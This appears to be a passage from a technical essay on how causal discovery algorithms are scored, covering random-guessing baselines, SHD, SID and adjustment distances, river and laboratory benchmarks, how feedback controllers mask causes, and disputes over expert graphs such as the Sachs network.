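Petersen (2024), in *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?*, argues that every evaluation should include a negative control, a method that uses no information from the data. She compares this to testing a fertiliser. If researchers only compare it with another fertiliser, they can't tell whether either one works, so they also need an unfertilised plot. Studies of causal discovery usually compare a new algorithm with older ones and leave out the negative control.

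Her control places the same number of connections as the algorithm did, but at random. For connections without direction, the expected scores have exact formulas. Let $m_{\text{true}}$ be the number of connections in the true graph, $m_{\text{est}}$ the number in the returned graph and $m_{\max}$ the number possible. The number of hits then follows a hypergeometric distribution, the same one that describes drawing coloured balls from an urn without putting them back, and

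$$E[TP]=\frac{m_{\text{est}}\,m_{\text{true}}}{m_{\max}},\qquad E[\text{precision}]=\frac{m_{\text{true}}}{m_{\max}},\qquad E[\text{recall}]=\frac{m_{\text{est}}}{m_{\max}}$$

$$E[F_1]=\frac{2\,m_{\text{est}}\,m_{\text{true}}}{m_{\max}\,(m_{\text{est}}+m_{\text{true}})}$$

A random guess has an expected precision equal to the density of the true graph and an expected recall equal to its own density, so guessing more connections raises expected recall without lowering expected precision. In Petersen's opening example, the true graph connects 8 of the 10 possible pairs among five variables. Random graphs with 7 connections had a median precision of 0.86 and a median recall of 0.75, which would look respectable in a results table.

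The same distribution provides a test: how often would a random graph get at least as many hits as the algorithm? Petersen limits the exact formulas to undirected connections because, in a graph without loops, the arrows already drawn restrict where the next can go. Summary graphs that allow loops have no such restriction, so the formulas also work for the tank's twelve directed arrows. The chance that three random arrows include at least two hits is

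$$\frac{\binom{4}{2}\binom{8}{1}+\binom{4}{3}}{\binom{12}{3}}=\frac{52}{220}\approx 0.24$$

Almost one in four random graphs would do as well as the algorithm, so its precision of 2/3 is little evidence that it learned anything from the log.

Petersen then re-examined a published comparison with an expert graph. The data covered 3,145 Danish men and 22 variables related to depression and heart disease. The researchers had set an algorithm called temporal PC to return 30 connections, the same number as in a graph drawn by two experts, and 10 of them matched, a precision of only one third. Random guessing would give about four matches, and its chance of giving ten or more is 0.002, so the algorithm did better than guessing.

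She also ran five algorithms on the Sachs data, a popular benchmark of signalling molecules in single cells, whose accepted graph has 11 nodes and 20 arrows. For each algorithm she generated 1,000 random graphs with the same number of connections:

| Algorithm | Connections returned | SHD | Average SHD of random graphs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 24 | 23 | 31.5 | 0.001 |
| NOTEARS | 16 | 22 | 27.1 | 0.050 |
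| LiNGAM | 33 | 30 | 34.4 | 0.083 |
| GES | 30 | 30 | 34.2 | 0.114 |
| BOSS | 32 | 35 | 35.2 | 0.510 |

The empty graph has an SHD of 20, lower than that of all five algorithms. NOTEARS has the lowest SHD of the five, partly because it returned fewer arrows, but PC does much better relative to guessing. BOSS is indistinguishable from guessing. Petersen recommends either tuning algorithms to return the same number of connections before comparing them, or comparing their p-values.

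I would be careful with the p-values, though, because they measure the evidence that an algorithm beats guessing, not its accuracy. If an algorithm returned 100 arrows for the lathe and only five were right, the p-value would still be about 0.01. Petersen herself calls random placement a very crude hypothesis and says that an algorithm should beat it by a wide margin. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2025) builds a different baseline by shuffling the variables' names on a graph, which preserves the graph's shape, including any node with unusually many arrows.

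Negative controls can also show which measures are informative. Petersen ran PC on simulated data with ten variables and 400 observations. With 15 of the 45 possible connections present, PC averaged an SHD of 10.1, clearly better than the 21.3 for random graphs. With 30 present, PC's average precision for connections was still 0.85, but random graphs reached 0.66, and no measure reliably separated PC from random graphs. Even in the sparse case, the measures of arrow direction varied too much between runs to separate PC from guessing.

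Deng, Lee and Aragam (2026) used this method in *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* to test an algorithm for yes/no data and counts. In each of 1,000 runs per setting, they drew a random graph with as many arrows as their algorithm had returned. In one of the sparse settings with ten yes/no variables, the algorithm's average SHD was 2.3, against 16.9 for the random graphs. In every setting, the random graph did as well as the algorithm in at most 0.7% of runs. This is good evidence that the algorithm extracts information from the data, but the simulated data followed the model that the algorithm assumes, and data from a real plant won't fit that model as closely.

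### Other choices that change the score

Counting self-links can inflate a score, because an algorithm can get them right by always reporting them. Such an algorithm would gain 23 hits on the cryoplant if self-links counted. If the tank's key and the algorithm's output both included four self-links, precision would rise from 0.67 to 0.86 and recall from 0.50 to 0.75. Wu and colleagues leave self-links out of their rankings because several of the methods they compare set those links to zero by hand.

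Weak arrows are harder to score. Suppose the tank's engineers had labelled D→T weak because the controller hides most of its effect. If weak arrows count as absent, the algorithm's recall rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and its SHD falls from 3 to 2. But if an algorithm correctly found D→T, that arrow would then count as a false positive. It seems better to leave weak arrows out of the count, or to report recall for strong and weak arrows separately.

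The score also depends on how time lags are treated. If the algorithm reports that T acts on V after two steps when the true delay is one, summary scoring counts a hit, while lag-specific scoring counts a false arrow and a miss. Allowing five possible lags also turns the tank's 12 possible arrows into 60, of which four are real, so the expected precision of guessing falls from 1/3 to 1/15. Summary scoring has a drawback too, because false alarms add up over lags as they do over pairs of sensors. With five lags and a 1% false-alarm rate for each, the rate for the summary arrow is about 5%.

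Some algorithms return a class of Markov equivalent graphs. *The Causal Chambers* (2024), which tests methods on physical devices, computes precision and recall for every graph in the class. Reporting only the best score would be another way of using the true graph to choose the algorithm's answer.

### Scoring answers about interventions

All these measures weight every arrow equally, which can be misleading. Wahl and Runge give the example of a long chain of variables in which each one affects all the later ones. If an algorithm reverses a single arrow in the middle, the SHD is only 1, but the recovered graph implies that nothing in the first half of the chain affects anything in the second.

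Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, proposed counting wrong conclusions about interventions instead. To see how this works, rewire the tank's controller so that it reads the inflow instead of the thermometer. The arrows are now D→V, D→T, V→T and T→Q, and there is no loop. An engineer who wants to estimate the effect of V on T from the log can't use their raw correlation, because D moves both. But she can compare moments at which D was the same. This is called adjustment. In general, it is enough to adjust for the parents of the variable that one intends to set:

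$$f(y \mid do(x))=\int f(y \mid x,p)\,f(p)\,dp$$

Here $do(x)$ means setting X to the value $x$, and $p$ stands for the values of X's parents. If Y is a parent of X, the rule is that X has no effect on Y, since otherwise the graph would contain a loop.

The structural intervention distance (SID) applies this rule to the returned graph, for every ordered pair of variables, and counts how many of the resulting formulas are wrong according to the true graph. Consider two algorithms run on the rewired tank:

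- The first misses D→V. According to its graph, V has no parents, so the engineer adjusts for nothing. She gets the effects of V on T and on Q wrong, and she also mistakes the correlation between V and D for an effect of V on D. The SID is 3.
- The second finds all four arrows and adds a false one, V→Q. The engineer adjusts for one variable more than necessary in a few cases, but every formula is still correct. The SID is 0.

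Both algorithms have an SHD of 1. For anyone who wants to estimate effects, the second graph is clearly better.

However, the SID is zero for any returned graph that has no loops and contains all the true arrows, no matter how many false ones it adds. If the true graph is empty, for example, a loop-free graph with as many arrows as possible has a perfect SID but the worst possible SHD. Reporting both scores is an easy remedy, since SHD favours algorithms that draw too few arrows and SID favours those that draw too many.

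Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald (2024) generalized the SID to a family of distances in *Adjustment Identification Distance*. An adjustment identification distance (AID) starts with a strategy for reading formulas off a graph, meant to represent how someone would use the graph. It counts the formulas from the returned graph that fail in the true one. With parent adjustment, the AID is the SID. Adjusting for parents is valid but tends to give imprecise estimates, so Henckel and colleagues add a version that uses the statistically most efficient adjustment set. Another version adjusts for all of a variable's ancestors, meaning everything upstream of it. That distance is zero exactly when the returned graph respects the causal order of the true one.

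These versions can give very different scores. Suppose each of ten variables acts directly on all later ones, and an algorithm returns only the chain from each variable to the next. Parent adjustment then gets 64 of the 90 effects wrong, while ancestor adjustment gets none.

The choice of measure can also change which algorithm scores better. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) compared FLOP and DirectLiNGAM on 50 simulated graphs with 50 variables each in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*. FLOP had the better SHD, and DirectLiNGAM had the better ancestor AID. They argue that a benchmark's designers decide what counts as success when they choose a measure, often without defending the choice. I think this is right, and in practice it means that a ranking by SHD is of little use to an engineer who wants to know what will happen when she opens a valve.

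### What loops do to these measures

Precision, recall, F1, AUROC and SHD work for graphs with loops, because they only compare arrows. The SID and the AIDs are defined only for graphs without loops. Parent adjustment assumes that a variable has no effect on its own parents. In the original tank, V and T are parents of each other, so the rule wrongly implies that neither affects the other, even when it uses the correct graph. If we applied the SID mechanically, the true graph would have a positive distance from itself. The cryoplant's graph has many loops, so the SID can't score it either.

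One way to avoid loops is to use the full time graph. The reference graph must then include time lags, which a simulator can supply but the cryoplant's experts did not.

A second option is to score ancestor relations instead of direct arrows. *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure* (2024) does this with precision and recall. A is an ancestor of B if it affects B by any route, a definition that works with or without loops. The original tank has seven such relations: D affects T, V and Q; T affects V and Q; and V affects T and Q. The algorithm's three arrows imply that D affects V and that T affects V and Q. All three are true, so precision rises from 2/3 to 1, while recall falls from 1/2 to 3/7. The arrow D→V was wrong only in showing the effect as direct, which is a minor mistake for an operator tracing a fault.

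Wahl and Runge compare graphs by the independences they imply. Their basic measure counts the cases in which one graph implies that two variables are independent given some set of others and the other graph does not. The measure also works for graphs with loops, but the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of nodes. The cryoplant graph's 23 nodes give about 530 million cases, so in practice one would have to check a random sample.

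### Measuring the effects themselves

Every score so far relies on the reference graph being correct. Gentzel, Garant and Jensen (2019), in *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data*, argued for comparing a model's predictions with the measured effects of interventions. They found that researchers rarely did this, and that doing so gave substantially different results from using structural measures and synthetic data. *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions* (2016) had already argued for this kind of comparison.

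For the tank, an engineer could force the valve open and record the temperature. The algorithm's graph has no route from V to T, so it predicts no change, and its error equals the actual rise in temperature. This test needs no expert graph and, unlike counting arrows, distinguishes serious mistakes from trivial ones.

Petersen partly agrees. She advises researchers to choose measures that fit the intended use, and to include measures of intervention effects if they want to estimate those effects. Henckel and colleagues defend measures that need only the two graphs. Distances that use data generally require large samples and are feasible only for small graphs, and their results depend on tuning and on how the analyst estimates the distributions. A graph-only distance also works with an expert graph that has no equations attached. *A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal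 Graphs* (2023) proposes a compromise that uses passive data to estimate how far apart the two graphs' predictions are. This measure distinguishes large errors from small ones, but it still takes one of the graphs as the truth.

The preference for real data is also contested. *Position* (2025) argues that causal machine learning needs rigorous synthetic experiments for more people to adopt it.

The measured effect of a change depends on the test conditions. If the engineer warms the tank's inflow while the controller is running, the controller cancels most of the effect, so a graph without D→T makes a nearly correct prediction. With the controller disconnected, the same change heats the tank, and the missing arrow becomes a serious error. A fair test would include both conditions, but the cryoplant dataset covers only steady operation and can't be used to test either one.

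## How well do algorithms recover the graphs of real systems?

Researchers rarely test causal discovery on real systems whose graphs they know well. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (Brouillard, Squires and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 167 papers from major machine-learning conferences. About 62% used some real data, but four in five of the real datasets had 20 variables or fewer. Of the papers with real data, 35% used only the Sachs data on signalling molecules. Of the studies whose real data included interventions, 89% didn't check whether the algorithm could predict the effects of those interventions.

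Better evidence comes from a network of German rivers and from two laboratory devices that researchers built for this purpose.

### Rivers

A river network is a convenient test because water runs downhill, so a rise in flow at one station is followed by a rise at the next station downstream. *CausalRivers* (Stein, Shadaydeh et al., 2025) provides measurements of discharge, the volume of water passing a station each second. The data cover 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria, every 15 minutes from 2019 to 2023.

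An arrow in the graph leads from a station to the next one downstream. The researchers built the graph semi-automatically from the metadata of eight German agencies, remote sensing and Wikipedia articles about individual rivers, then checked every arrow by hand. The eastern German graph has 651 arrows and the Bavarian one has 490. These graphs are easier to trust than most expert graphs because anyone with a map can check whether one station lies downstream of another.

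River data are still difficult for these algorithms. Rain falls on many rivers at once, so the weather is a confounder, and the data don't include it. The delay between two stations also changes with the water level, because a fuller river flows faster, but many algorithms assume a fixed delay.

Running the algorithms on the whole graph isn't feasible, so Stein and colleagues cut it into small pieces. There are 1,196 connected pieces with three stations and 7,521 with five. Other sets contain only chains, or combine two distant pieces into a ten-station problem. For another set, the researchers removed the station above a river split, which leaves a hidden confounder.

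They compared the algorithms with some very simple rules. One sorts the stations by their average flow and draws an arrow from every smaller river to every larger one, because rivers usually grow downstream. A stricter version draws an arrow only to the next larger river. Another rule shifts two series against each other, finds the shift at which they correlate best, and draws an arrow from the series that leads. These are some of the AUROC scores:

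| Method | Random, 3 stations | Random, 5 | Chains, 5 | Hidden confounder, 5 | Two distant pieces, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Granger | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| VAR-LiNGAM | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| CDMI (Granger-type, with neural networks) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| PCMCI | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
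| Sort by average flow | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Next larger river | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Best-correlating shift | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Empty graph | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Linear Granger is the oldest method in the table and the most reliable. But on random three-station pieces, it scores only three points higher than sorting the stations by average flow, which scores 14 points higher than PCMCI.

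The sorting rule reduces five years of readings to one average per station and ignores the order of events. It can't get a perfect score, because with three stations it always draws three arrows and only two are real. Even if every river grew downstream, it would classify both real arrows and three of the four false ones correctly, for an AUROC of (1 + 3/4)/2, or about 0.88. Its actual score of 0.79 is not far below that maximum.

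Sorting by flow uses a fact about rivers, so it isn't a negative control in Petersen's sense. It is closer to a guess by someone who knows a little about the system.

On the ten-station problems, the ranking of methods depends on the measure. With the best cutoff for each method, linear Granger reaches an F1 of 0.48, while the three simple rules in the table reach 0.25 to 0.36. Another rule, which draws one arrow from each station, to the station most correlated with it among those that lag behind it, has an F1 of 0.53, higher than linear Granger's, but its AUROC of 0.75 is lower.

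PCMCI does much better when some of the stations are unrelated. With two connected stations and one unrelated station, its AUROC is 0.83, slightly above linear Granger's 0.80. But an algorithm can score this high without identifying which way the water flows. Only one of the six possible arrows is real. An algorithm that detected the link between the two connected stations, and gave both directions the same confidence, would rank the real arrow above four false ones and tie it with the fifth, for an AUROC of 4.5/5, or 0.90.

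All these scores are probably too optimistic. Stein and colleagues ran most of the established algorithms at five time resolutions, from 15 minutes to a day, with and without normalising the data, and with two maximum lags. That makes at least 20 versions of each algorithm, and the table shows the one with the best average AUROC. Choosing that version requires knowing the correct graph, as does choosing the best cutoff. The researchers warn that their protocol may overstate performance, both for this reason and because AUROC doesn't account for the difficulty of choosing a cutoff. The algorithms also weren't tuned equally, since CDMI ran on the full sets with a single configuration.

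More data did not reliably help. For 42 stations around the Elbe, the researchers compared results from five years of data with results from one month of almost no rain. Linear Granger scored 0.85 on the five years and 0.86 on the dry month. PCMCI scored higher on the dry month, 0.69 against 0.60, perhaps because weather confounded the river data less, but DYNOTEARS fell from 0.79 to 0.60.

Training on other rivers helped more. Causal Pretraining trains a neural network on simulated examples to turn a set of time series directly into a graph. On random five-station pieces from eastern German rivers, it did no better than PCMCI. Stein and colleagues then trained it further on five-station pieces from Bavaria, with the correct graphs provided. Its scores in eastern Germany rose on every test set, and on half of them it beat the best earlier result.

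This is an impressive improvement, but it's unclear what the network learned. The researchers chose the final network by its score on "Random 5", which is also the name of one of the eastern German test sets, so they may have used some of the test answers to select it. The network also received the flows without normalisation, which showed which rivers were larger, so it may have learned something like the sorting rule. That would be useful for a third river system, but an engineer could train a similar network for a cryogenic plant only with correct graphs of similar plants.

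### Causal chambers

*The Causal Chambers* describes two computer-controlled devices. The wind tunnel has two fans, a hatch, four barometers, a speaker and a microphone. The light tunnel has a lamp, light sensors and two rotating polarisers, filters that dim the light depending on the angle between them. The computer can set most of the variables, such as the fans' power or the lamp's colour, and the sensors measure the rest.

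The team first drew the graphs from the physics of the devices and preliminary experiments, then ran a randomised trial for each arrow. To test the arrow from a fan to the air pressure, for example, the computer chose one of two fan settings at random, kept every other setting the same, waited, and recorded the pressure. After many repetitions, a statistical test compared the readings under the two settings.

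In the light tunnel's standard configuration, all 57 arrows passed with p-values below $10^{-11}$. In the wind tunnel, 41 of 42 arrows passed clearly. The exception was the effect of the exhaust fan on the barometer at the air intake, which had a p-value of 0.082. The team collected these data on a windy day, when the outside pressure fluctuated by about 100 pascals and the fan changed the reading by only a few pascals. A more powerful test gave a p-value of 0.029, and the arrow stayed in the graph.

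These trials are much better evidence than an engineer's judgement, but only for the arrows that the graph contains. The team points out that a missing arrow doesn't rule out an effect, since some effects may be too weak to detect. If an algorithm found such an effect, it would be counted as a false positive and lower the algorithm's precision, so recall is the more trustworthy score here.

The team tried three algorithms on subsets of the variables:

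- **GES**, which searches for the graph with the best score, received 10,000 readings from the light tunnel without interventions.
- **UT-IGSP** also received readings from interventions, but not the information about which variable each one had changed.
- **PCMCI+** received a time series of 10,000 readings from the wind tunnel, recorded while the computer varied the inputs in random walks.

GES and UT-IGSP found the strong, linear effects of the lamp on the light sensors and the electric current. They had trouble with the effects of the polarisers and some small, weak lights beside the sensors. PCMCI+ found few of the real arrows and did about as well as random guessing.

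The polarisers show how a large effect can be nearly invisible to an algorithm. The light that reaches the last sensor follows

$$I = \beta_0 + \beta_1\cos^2(\theta_1-\theta_2)$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two angles. Suppose that both angles vary independently and uniformly over a full turn. If we know $\theta_1$ but not $\theta_2$, the difference between them could still be anything, so $\theta_1$ alone gives no information about $I$. The same is true of $\theta_2$. Yet turning either polariser can take the light from its brightest to its darkest level. An algorithm that begins by testing pairs of variables would delete both arrows, however good its independence test, because faithfulness fails.

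The failure of PCMCI+ is harder to explain, because the team considers the data a good match for the method. Its test detects only linear dependence, and the air pressure depends on the square of the fan speed, but a linear test should still detect this relationship. Fan speeds are never negative, and for a speed spread evenly between zero and its maximum, the correlation between the speed and its square is 0.97. Still, this was one algorithm with one group of settings on one recording, and the team presents its case studies as illustrations, not as a full benchmark.

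### Algorithms against simple knowledge

*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested many more algorithms on 13 real datasets, including both chambers. It treated each dataset as a table of independent readings, so the algorithms couldn't use time order. Without interventions, the best average F1 was 0.39. FoundCause, a pretrained network that had led on simulated data, scored 0.62 on one family of simulated systems but 0.21 on the real data.

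Seven of the algorithms could also use interventions. On the seven datasets that include them, interventions improved the scores of four algorithms, hardly changed the scores of two and lowered the score of one. Interventions are extremely informative in theory, but an algorithm has to be able to exploit them.

The light tunnel shows how much the choice of baseline matters. GIES, a version of GES that uses interventions, had an F1 of 0.53 and an SHD of 71. The empty graph has an SHD of 57, so GIES did worse by that measure than if it had returned no arrows. But its two scores imply that it returned about 94 arrows and that about 40 were right. Placing 94 arrows at random among the graph's 38 variables would get only about four right, so GIES clearly learned a lot from the data.

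Every arrow in the light tunnel's graph leads from something the computer sets to something a sensor measures, and the list of parts shows which variables are which. Someone who had read that list and placed 94 arrows at random from settings to sensors would get about 20 right. GIES still does better than this more demanding baseline, but by a factor of two instead of ten.

The river results are similar. Most algorithms do much better than a method that uses no knowledge of the system, but little or no better than one that uses a single basic fact about it. This matters for plants because their engineers always know such facts. For the cryoplant, a fair baseline would be to draw an arrow along every pipe in the flow diagram. An algorithm would be useful to the engineers if it found effects that the diagram doesn't show, but comparing its score with random guessing can't measure that.

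### How a controller hides a cause

In the chambers' standard configurations, the computer chooses the inputs without regard to the sensor readings, whereas most industrial plants have controllers that react to them. In the tank, a good controller hides the arrow D→T by cancelling the inflow's effect on the temperature.

Write each variable as its deviation from its normal value, and suppose that the temperature follows a linear equation:

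$$T_t = aT_{t-1} + dD_{t-1} + bV_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $d$ is the direct effect of the inflow and $b$ is the effect of the valve. Many controllers adjust the valve a little at each step for as long as the temperature is wrong. This gives the valve a memory of its own position:

$$V_t = V_{t-1} - kT_{t-1}$$

Now suppose that the inflow stays colder than normal for some time. Ignore the noise, and assume that $k$ is small enough for the system to settle. The valve stops moving only when $T=0$. Putting this into the temperature equation gives

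$$0 = dD + bV \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V = -\frac{d}{b}D$$

The inflow affects the temperature directly with strength $d$, and through the controller's response with strength $b \times (-d/b) = -d$. These two effects cancel, so the temperature ends up at its normal value whatever the inflow is, even if $d$ is very large. The valve tracks the inflow perfectly, although the graph has no arrow from D to V.

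In practice the cancellation isn't exact. The inflow keeps changing and the valve takes a few steps to adjust, so the temperature moves briefly after every change. A test with unlimited data would detect these movements, so the tank only nearly violates faithfulness. But with a limited log, an algorithm that tests D and T alone can still delete the real arrow, as if the cancellation were exact.

Granger tests and PCMCI can do better because they control for the valve position and the earlier temperature. With both held fixed, the inflow has its full effect $d$ on the next temperature. But the valve position almost determines the inflow, so the inflow has little variation left to test.

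The algorithm needs more data when the controller is better. Suppose $d=1$ and the inflow and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1. If the valve and the earlier temperature gave no information about the inflow, the partial correlation between D and the next T would be $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, and about 15 readings would usually be enough to detect it. If the inflow's standard deviation given the valve and the earlier temperature is only 0.1, the partial correlation falls to about 0.10, and detecting it takes about 800 readings.

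An algorithm may also draw the false arrow D→V. In principle, it can rule this arrow out by taking the temperature into account, because the controller responds only to the thermometer. But a good controller keeps the temperature almost constant. If the log rounds or averages away the small changes that remain, the recorded temperature no longer explains why the valve follows the inflow. The algorithm then draws D→V and misses D→T.

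*How PC-based Methods Err* (Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a similar cancellation, in which X affects Y directly with strength 2 and through a chain of two other variables with strength −2. The PC algorithm finds X and Y independent and removes the arrow between them, but it keeps the chain, which implies that they are dependent. The output therefore contradicts one of the algorithm's tests, and a user who checks for such contradictions will know that something is wrong. The paper also shows that other errors produce no contradiction.

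The wind tunnel can reproduce the tank's problem with real hardware. In its "pressure-control" configuration, the computer adjusts both fans to keep the air pressure steady. Randomised trials confirmed the arrows from the pressure to the two fans. *The Causal Chambers* reports no causal discovery on data from this configuration, but such data would be a good test of whether algorithms can recover causal links when a controller holds a variable steady.

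### Loops, timescales and exact relations

A controller also creates a loop, which in the tank is T⇄V. Brouillard and colleagues list having no loops as a standard assumption of causal discovery, and note that researchers often leave known loops out of the answer key for the Sachs data. The river pieces and the chambers' standard graphs also have no loops. Good results on these systems are therefore weak evidence that the same methods would work on the cryoplant, where the helium circulates in one large loop.

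Feedback loops distort the results most when the controller responds faster than the log is sampled. Suppose the controller follows the simpler rule $V=-kT$ and responds within a single logged interval. Then $T=-V/k$ in every row of the log, and regressing temperature on valve position gives a slope of $-1/k$, whatever the value of $b$. This slope comes from inverting the controller's rule and carries no information about how steam affects temperature. It even has the wrong sign, since opening the valve heats the tank.

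Faster logging would separate the two effects, but a plant also has slow processes. If the valve reacts within a second and the product's quality responds an hour later, one-second steps require 3,600 lags. With four series, each regression then has 14,400 coefficients. Hourly steps make the regression manageable, but the control loop then acts within a single row of data.

Stein and colleagues faced the same trade-off with the rivers. At a resolution of 15 minutes, five lags cover only 75 minutes, which is too short to capture the delay between distant stations. At a resolution of one day, the delay between neighbouring stations disappears. A longer record at the same resolution wouldn't solve this. Faltenbacher and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Miersch and colleagues in which methods like PCMCI missed some key mechanisms that cause floods, even with very large samples.

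Exact relations cause a different failure. Suppose the controller calculates the valve's position from the last temperature without error, so that $V_{t-1}=-kT_{t-2}$. To test V→T, PCMCI holds the causes of the valve's position fixed, here only $T_{t-2}$. But fixing $T_{t-2}$ also fixes the valve's position. With no variation left in that position, the test finds no dependence and the algorithm drops a real arrow.

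Duplicate sensors can have a similar effect on Granger tests. If the tank has two thermometers with identical readings, removing either one doesn't worsen the prediction of Q, because the other remains. Both thermometers therefore fail the test, and the algorithm omits the link from temperature to quality.

When an exact control rule sets the steam valve, an operator could add small random adjustments to the controller's commands. Because these adjustments don't depend on the temperature, the temperature's response to them would show the effect of the steam. The chambers' inputs are designed to vary independently in this way, but a plant in steady operation may provide almost no such variation.

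## How can anyone tell whether the expert graph is right?

When an algorithm disagrees with an expert graph, the expert graph may be wrong. The engineers may have drawn an effect that doesn't exist or missed one that does. A graph can also be accurate for the plant but wrong for a particular log, because the log contains different variables or covers a different timescale. More evidence can correct a wrong arrow, but sometimes two competent engineers draw different graphs because they chose different variables, and no fact about the plant makes one choice better.

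### One plant, several correct graphs

If the tank's log has no temperature readings, we have to remove temperature from the graph. Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Compatibility*, give the standard rule for removing variables. An arrow goes from A to B wherever a route leads from A to B through removed variables only, and a double-headed arrow joins A and B wherever removed variables act on both. The rule is for graphs without loops, so for the tank we apply it to the full time graph and then collapse the time steps.

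Without T, the tank's graph has the arrows D→V, D→Q and V→Q, plus a double-headed arrow between V and Q because temperature acts on both. All four arrows in the original graph involve T, so deleting T and its arrows would leave an empty answer key. An algorithm that found all three correct single-headed arrows would then have a precision of zero.

Changing the timescale can have a similar effect. If the log contains only daily averages of D and T, and the controller cancels any lasting change in the inflow, a graph with no arrow is about right. An engineer who watches the tank second by second would also be right to draw D→T.

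Some variables don't fit a causal graph well. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate this with total cholesterol, the sum of two kinds called LDL and HDL. In their simplified model, one extra unit of LDL raises a heart disease score by 2, and one extra unit of HDL lowers it by 1. A researcher who records only the total would find that each extra unit goes with an average increase of 0.5 in the score. But raising the total by one unit need not produce that increase, because the effect depends on which kind of cholesterol is raised. The arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease therefore has no single correct strength or sign.

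The cryoplant's graph may have the same problem, since one of its nodes stands for a compressor with 22 sensors. An arrow from that node to the next subsystem could be right for some ways of disturbing the compressor and wrong for others.

Jørgensen and colleagues show that almost any set of variables fits a causal model, and usually several, if the analyst can decide afterwards which intervention each action corresponds to. Bad variables can therefore go unnoticed. The choice of variables is an assumption in its own right, as Kugler and colleagues also point out.

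It would help to know how often experts agree, but benchmarks rarely measure this. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), which tests language models on six published graphs, acknowledges that these graphs may reflect their makers' choices about the level of detail, and that no alternative versions or estimates of expert agreement exist. Some of the "false positives" it counts may therefore be real causal links. The cryoplant's engineers likewise warned that other people might divide the plant differently. Having two teams draw the graph independently would at least show which arrows depend on who draws them.

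### Checking the keys against the literature

Many benchmark graphs describe things scientists have studied extensively, such as diseases or cells. In *Consistency evaluation of benchmarks used for causal discovery*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked 11 popular real-world benchmarks against this research. Their software searches scientific databases for relevant papers and prompts language models to check whether each paper is consistent with the benchmark's graph. It processed 38,081 papers, or about 3,500 per benchmark.

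The benchmarks differed significantly in how well they agreed with the research. One reason for disagreement is that a graph stays fixed while new findings are published. Zhang and colleagues consider this especially harmful when researchers test language models on causal discovery. A model that has learned a recent finding can lose points for it.

The audit covers far more papers than any human panel could read, but its results depend on how well language models read them. Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can extract causal graphs from real academic texts, and the best model reached an F1 of only 0.535. Checking a given arrow is easier than extracting a whole graph, and newer models are probably better at both. Still, misread papers could make a good benchmark look inconsistent.

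A language model used to judge an expert graph may also have seen that graph in training. If it has read hundreds of papers calling the graph the "ground truth", it may be inclined to find support for it. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) warns that benchmark graphs can leak into training data, and recommends building new ones from papers that appeared after a model's training ended.

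Some arrows would be hard to check against the literature even for a perfect reader. A paper reporting that A raises B usually doesn't establish whether A affects B directly or through another variable in the benchmark. Papers also report effects more often than their absence, so it is harder to confirm that an arrow should be missing than that it should be present. For a particular cryogenic plant, there is hardly any literature to search.

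### The dispute over the Sachs network

The best-known disputed expert graph is the one used with the Sachs data on signalling molecules, which Karen Sachs and colleagues published in 2005. The data contain 7,466 measurements of human immune cells from nine experimental conditions, most of which involve chemicals that stimulate or inhibit particular molecules. Sachs and colleagues compared their results with a consensus network that biologists had assembled from many experiments over about two decades.

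Researchers disagree on how many arrows this network's key has. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) gives 17, Mooij and Heskes give 18 in *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data* (2013), Eulig and colleagues give 19, and *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* (2025) gives 20. Brouillard and colleagues, who include Karen Sachs, call the key "not definitive".

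Loops explain part of the variation. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021) notes that the biologists' network contains a two-way relationship, which many algorithms can't represent. Researchers therefore remove an arrow to break the loop, which suits the algorithms but doesn't make the network a better description of a cell. They don't always remove the same arrow. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026), for example, drops the one from PIP3 to Plcγ.

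Researchers also disagree about the direction of the arrow between Raf and Mek. In the accepted pathway, Raf acts on Mek, which acts on Erk, but the analysis by Mooij and Heskes points from Mek to Raf. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) also finds the reversed arrow, and reports that later work by Mooij and others treats this as a fundamental flaw of the network. Both directions may be real. Ramsey and Andrews (2018), in *FASK with Interventional Knowledge Recovers Edges from the Sachs Model*, recovered a loop between Raf and Mek, and say this is consistent with the literature.

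Ramsey and Andrews went through the network arrow by arrow and found it "somewhat unclear" what the ground truth is. The arrow from Erk to Akt wasn't in the original list of expected effects, but Sachs and colleagues confirmed it with their own experiment. The arrow from PKA to Erk appears in the biologists' diagram, but the paper calls it unconfirmed. Ramsey and Andrews also added eight undirected links where the evidence supported a connection but didn't show its direction.

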